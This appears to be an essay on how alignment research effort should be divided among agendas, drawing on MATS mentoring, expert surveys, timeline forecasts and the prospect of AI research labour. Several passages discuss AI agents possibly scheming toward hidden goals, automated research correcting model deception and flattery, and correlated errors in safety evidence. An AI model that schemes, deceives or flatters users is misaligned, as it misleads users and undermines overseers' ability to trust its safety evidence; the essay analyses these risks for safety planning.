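Dalrymple's change of mind shows how far one person's views can move. His odds of AI causing extinction fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.07, a shift that would require evidence about 12 times as likely in a world where AI doesn't cause extinction as in one where it does. He may have seen evidence that strong. He once described himself as "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", according to The Cognitive Revolution's July 2026 podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening*, but has since turned to an approach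 based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. In the 2025 ratings, experts disagreed most about building verifiable AI architectures, so people who took up that work on his advice had entered one of the field's most contested areas.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes the uncertainty using a scale of difficulty, borrowed from Chris Olah, that runs from trivial to impossible, with steam engines, the Apollo programme and a famous unsolved mathematical problem in between. The essay's guess is that alignment is 10% to 20% done and is probably harder than making steam engines safe but easier than Apollo. If so, the right approach would be large teams building on each other's work, and mentor lineages would be good at producing such teams. If alignment is more like the mathematical problem, much current work won't carry over to superintelligence, and success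 may depend on an idea that only a few people are pursuing or that nobody has had yet.

### Do mentors know better than others?

Mentors have seen failed projects that nobody published, and can recognize a proposal that repeats one. This probably makes them good judges of whether an agenda will work, but it is less clear that it helps them judge whether the agenda would matter.

One critic of MATS's selection process thinks that most MATS mentors who do good research don't necessarily know what is most important for the field, and that people recognized as good strategists can't necessarily recognize others. Someone replying on MATS's behalf agreed that more and more mentors mainly look for people who can carry out research well, and called this an advantage. Many of the mentors the critic admired also seemed to believe that trainees could learn strategy on the job. The critic agreed that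 they often can, but still wanted recruits to care deeply about existential risk. Another mentor doubted even that criterion, and preferred people who badly want to understand how intelligence works.

Both sides could be right about mentors. A mentor can teach a trainee to build a good monitor without knowing whether the field needs monitors more than theory. But someone else then has to decide how many monitoring mentors to accept. At MATS, the advisors and staff decide, and the advisors mostly rate people in their own areas.

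The expert survey has the same weakness, which is easier to see in its numbers. An area's average rating combines two things:

average rating = merit of the area + generosity of the people who rated it.

If different people rate each area, averaging cannot separate an area's promise from its raters' generosity. If the experts on monitoring AI agents were half a point too generous on both importance and tractability, the corrected promise score would be 4.17 × 3.72 ≈ 15.5, and the area would fall from 4th place to about 23rd. Generosity is a real possibility, since 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions, though respondents may have good reasons for working in the areas they chose. Answers were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research.

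A programme could fix much of this with little extra work by having every advisor rate the same five or six applications from across the field, as well as those in their own specialty. If interpretability advisors gave the shared applications an average of 7 and agent foundations advisors gave them 5.5, staff would know that a 7 means different things from the two groups. This would show which advisors score more generously, but not whether they share a mistaken view of which dangers are real.

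No survey described here provides a track record that would help readers decide whether to trust expert ratings. The closest evidence is in AE Studio's 2024 *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, which reported that about 125 alignment researchers were impressively accurate at predicting which technical directions their colleagues found promising. They may have predicted opinion in the field well partly because they had all heard the same opinions. The same researchers generally doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

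Some ratings of tractability can soon be checked. They concern whether $10 million would bring measurable progress within two years, and for areas that received about that much in early 2025, the two years end in early 2027. If highly rated areas progressed no more than others with similar funding, advisors' judgements of tractability would deserve less weight. The ratings of importance don't include a date by which they can be checked.

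### What spread these estimates would justify

We can use the experts' ratings of promise to measure how much progress in each area is worth when applying the rule for dividing people among agendas. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of a team adds the same amount, each area should get people in proportion to its score, and the effective number of areas would be about 71 out of 76. If returns follow a square root, each area should get people in proportion to the square of its score, and the effective number would be about 62. Even then, the top area would get only 3 researchers out of 100.

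Nobody should run a field that way, since most of these teams would be too small to achieve anything. The result also depends heavily on the five-point scale, which can't express very large differences. If a 4 meant work ten times as valuable as a 3, that work would get 100 times as many people under square-root returns.

Probabilities are a better input, though the available ones are only rough substitutes. If we treat the summit attendees' risk estimates as the chance that the field's leading approach is the wrong one, the middle half of their estimates implies a 50% to 86% chance that it is the right one. For Christiano, the chance for any one approach is at most 50%, and we have to invent how the rest is divided among several others.

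| Chance that each approach is the right one | Researchers out of 100 on the leading approach, square-root returns | The same, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 86% for the leader, 14% for one rival | 97 | 86 |
| 75% for the leader, 25% for one rival | 90 | 75 |
| 50% for each of two | 50 | 50 |
| 50% for the leader, 10% for each of five rivals | 83 | 50 |
| 30% for the leader, 10% for each of seven rivals | 56 | 30 |

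The third and fourth rows show that doubting the leading approach is not enough to justify spreading researchers widely. If returns grow with the square root of the number of researchers, someone who gives the leading approach even odds but has no strong second choice should still put most researchers on it.

Low estimates of risk don't automatically support concentration either. Dalrymple's 5–8% estimate assumes no further progress in alignment, so by his figures, alignment researchers can prevent extinction only in the 5–8% of futures where today's methods fail. In the rest, another researcher on the leading approach would make no difference. An optimist could reasonably conclude that newcomers should work on unusual agendas, or on something other than alignment.

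The MATS cohort of Winter 2024-25 was already spread across topics about as widely as would be best with logarithmic returns in the last row, since its largest track had 31% of the scholars. Its spread across assumptions is unknown. Suppose 90 out of 100 projects depend on lessons from today's models carrying over to much more capable ones. That split is right for someone who is 75% sure the lessons will carry over if returns are square-root, or 90% sure if returns are logarithmic. Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt, who are among the people newcomers hope to learn from, all doubt that current methods will still work on models that capable.

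## How short timelines and AI research labour change the balance

Testing a new agenda takes time, and the answer is worth less if little time is left to use it. Suppose a researcher on a known agenda produces 1 unit of useful work a year. An untested agenda has a 0.25 probability of producing 3 units a year and otherwise produces nothing, and it takes two years of work to find out which. A researcher who finds that it produces nothing goes back to the known agenda.

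If T years remain, staying produces T units. Trying the new agenda produces an average of 0.75 units in each of the first two years. After that, the researcher produces 3 units a year with a probability of 0.25 and 1 unit a year with a probability of 0.75, which averages 1.5. The total is

0.75 × 2 + 1.5 × (T − 2) = 1.5T − 1.5,

which beats T only if more than three years remain. If one year is enough to tell, the total is 1.5T − 0.75, and the threshold is a year and a half.

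| Years left | Stay | Try, two-year test | Try, one-year test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.5 | 14.25 |

Paul Christiano's warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years is right at the threshold for a two-year test. Other forecasters also shortened their timelines in 2026. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project had expected AI companies to value AI coders above all their human software engineers by late 2029, and now expects this by mid 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. Alignment research could still matter after either date, but people might be doing much less of it.

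Someone who is unsure how much time is left shouldn't plan only for the most likely date. Suppose there is a 70% chance that two years remain and a 30% chance that ten do. Trying the new agenda loses 0.5 units in the first case and gains 3.5 in the second, so it gains 0.7 on average.

The threshold also falls if other researchers use the result. If one of ten researchers runs the two-year test and all ten switch when it succeeds, the threshold is about 2.1 years. If the other nine belong to lineages that ignore the result, it stays at three years.

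The example leaves out the cost of retraining and the chance that a test gives the wrong answer. Most seriously, it assumes that a good year can make up for a bad one, when a shared error may be irreversible. If everyone works on the known agenda and its main assumption is false, they may find out only when a dangerous system is already in use and no later work could undo the harm.

Suppose 99 people already work on the known agenda, and there is a 30% chance that their shared assumption is false. One more person would barely change what they achieve. If that person instead tried the untested agenda, and it didn't need the same assumption and had a 25% chance of producing something useful, there would be a 0.3 × 0.25 = 7.5% chance that the field had something useful when it would otherwise have had nothing. This could justify a test even with less than three years left, provided that early,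 unfinished work on the new agenda is of some use.

### Parallel and serial research at MATS

In 2023, MATS said that since the summer of 2022 it had been trying to parallelize alignment research as much as was prudent, given the mentors and trainees available. Its managers already expected powerful AI fairly soon. MATS thought careful serial research would be wiser if there were more time, because growing a field quickly is risky.

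Parallel work suits a short deadline only if the work can be divided. If an agenda has five steps that each take a year and depend on the previous one, it will take five years whether five or fifty people work on it.

MATS still runs many lines of research at once. In 2026, it moved to three fellowships a year to expand its capacity. In a January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd compared the programme to a hedge fund or an index fund. He was preparing for human-level AI in about 2033 and put the chance of it arriving by 2028 at 20%, but wanted to give the earlier dates extra weight because they would leave less time to prepare.

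But MATS now pays for serial work too, through its residency. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, residents control their research direction, and advisors give input without supervising them. One track is a two-year staff post for people developing their own agendas. The residency is a modest addition because it takes far fewer people than the fellowships.

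MATS hasn't abandoned its 2023 view, but Kidd now has a reason to support slow agendas even if time is short. In the interview, he argued that AI systems might do decades of technical work in much less time by working faster and in large numbers. The more people understand about these agendas beforehand, the easier it will be to hand them over to AI. He still considered the field's central ideas its best bets, and advised people who are good at developing existing agendas not to drop them to look for a new paradigm.

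Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that detailed plans using existing techniques look most valuable if little time remains, but that postponing all work whose benefits come later would mean losing something. Preparing for short timelines also builds a research community that could turn to other problems if more time remained. This is a reason for mentors to teach skills that trainees can take to another agenda.

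Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term agenda to fully understand how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems.

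This is a sensible response to a near-term danger, and the team still does some basic science. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. If two leading teams give up the same long-term agenda, even for good reasons, newcomers will have fewer mentors for it, and Kidd's AI assistants will have less existing research to build on.

### If AI systems do the trainee's job

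A trainee often spends most of a fellowship carrying out a plan that a mentor helped choose. As AI systems take over the coding and experiments, the value of research will depend more on whether the plan was worth carrying out.

Kidd expects something like this. His predictions use three types of researcher, which MATS drew from interviews with 31 research leaders and hiring managers:

- connectors turn theoretical arguments into new lines of experimental work;
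- iterators develop existing lines through experiments;
- amplifiers manage people and help teams grow.

Most people in the field are iterators, and most employers want to hire more of them. Kidd has predicted that as AI replaces or supplements iterators, mentors may again place more value on knowledge of AI safety strategy. The number of connectors might also surge, because AI agents would make their theoretical ideas easier to test. In the interview, however, he expected amplifiers to be most in demand within a year or two, and said that hardly anyone hires connectors. The ability to choose good problems could therefore become more valuable to the field without leading to many more jobs.

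One critic of MATS's selection process doubts that these types are real or capture much that matters. The types are based on what employers said they needed, so they may describe the job market better than what makes research succeed. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd wrote that the share of strong connectors in MATS cohorts seemed to have fallen, though their number had generally risen as the programme grew. If his prediction is right, MATS has been training a growing proportion of people for the work that AI will take over first.

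Anthropic gives a similar reason for recruiting senior people to its residency, which pays them the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It says that as models improve, the most important skills in AI research are increasingly framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing. But Anthropic's own researchers outline the problems, so residents will have little chance to use those skills at first.

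Recent experiments suggest that AI can already do more than carry out a mentor's plan, at least when success is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that train models to correct one failure at a time, such as deception or flattering users. Giving the agents ideas written by people at the start, as a mentor might, did not improve their results on these tasks.

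But people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that the team didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. A mentor may soon have little to add about how to fix a known problem, but still be needed to decide which problems matter and what would count as fixing them.

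AI systems are worse at that kind of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model tested in August agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time. There were only 92 pairs, so each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points.

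The 77% agreement figure overstates how much researchers agree, because it covers only pairs of proposals on which someone had a strong opinion. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed just 53% of the time. Discussion increased agreement, partly because some people had misread a proposal. If experienced researchers disagree this much, a trainee who learns to predict one mentor's preferences may not be learning what makes a proposal good. AI systems trained to match the preferences that researchers share would also learn any mistakes that researchers share.

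### Ten papers with the same flaw

AI labour could make correlated errors more common. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which today's AI agents help produce evidence that the next generation is safe, and each generation then does the same for its successor. It argues that this evidence could be convincing but badly wrong, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

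Their main example is a set of ten papers, each of which gives some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that it is scheming. Each paper would certainly be reassuring if the agent were safe, and would have a 50% chance of being reassuring if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results cut the chance of scheming to about 0.1%.

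Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI agents work, and that it has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers will be reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. After ten reassuring papers, the chance that the agent is scheming is therefore still about 17%, and more papers of the same kind would hardly reduce it. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that a large number of correct-looking papers can support far too much confidence.

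Bowkis and colleagues give reasons why AI agents doing research may make more correlated errors than human researchers, who also share assumptions. Agents often have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and similar data and training processes. If developers train several agents using the same automated judge, the agents can all pick up its biases. Two human trainees with the same mentor have at least had different lives and different teachers.

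In the earlier calculation, 100 people in five uniform lineages were worth about four independent judgements. If the errors of 100 copies of one model had a correlation of 0.8, the copies would be worth only 1.25 independent judgements. The lineages could also become less independent if all five relied heavily on the same model.

The argument is theoretical, and the real correlations could be lower. Researchers can use models from different companies, and cheap labour would make it easier to repeat experiments, which researchers seldom do now. A second copy of a model may well catch a coding mistake or a lucky result in the first copy's work, but it is less likely to notice an assumption that both copies make.

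A forum commenter suggested that if AI is going to produce most of the science, MATS should concentrate on training people to find flaws in it. Someone replied on MATS's behalf that two AI systems might be able to find the flaws in each other's plans. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason not to rely on this when the systems are closely related. They also list keeping research broad enough among the tasks that people find hard to supervise, so asking AI agents to maintain that breadth is not a safe solution.

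In most fields, later results expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment can't safely rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the error. So the time calculation still has its main omission, even if AI labour makes research cheaper.

### Larger agendas or more agendas

Until now, the number of people a mentor could supervise has limited how far one agenda could grow. AI agents loosen that limit. Suppose five agendas have ten researchers each, and one of them gains agents that do the work of another 100. Counting people, the effective number of agendas is still 5. Counting work, it is

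150² / (110² + 4 × 10²) = 1.8.

Lists of mentors and trainees would show no change. The field would also lose a source of new organizations. An AI agent might notice an opening like the one that led Jesse Hoogland to a new agenda, but unlike a trainee, it won't leave to found an organization.

The same labour could make neglected agendas quick to test. In the example at the start of this section, trying the new agenda is worthwhile only if the time left is at least one and a half times the length of the test. If agents cut a two-year test to three months, that threshold would fall from three years to four and a half months. This holds even if AI speeds up the known agenda by the same factor.

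An uneven speed-up could have the opposite effect. If AI doubles the yearly output of the known agenda and does nothing for the untested one, the threshold for a two-year test rises from three years to twelve. If it triples the known agenda's output, the test is never worthwhile. Current evidence suggests uneven gains, because agents do best on tasks where a benchmark or working code can show whether they have succeeded. AI could therefore strengthen the pull Wentworth described towards easily measured work.

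Some neglected work is easier to check. Bowkis and colleagues count proving a mathematical result among the tasks with clear criteria, so AI research labour could help agent foundations a great deal. People would still have to decide whether a theorem is useful for understanding real AI systems.

Much will depend on who gets the AI labour. MATS gave each fellow in its autumn cohort a compute budget of $8,000 a month, and its residency has no fixed compute limit. A programme could reserve some of its compute for short tests of agendas that have no mentor, and run them on models from more than one company. It would also need people who can tell whether a test has succeeded, and a neglected agenda may have very few of them.
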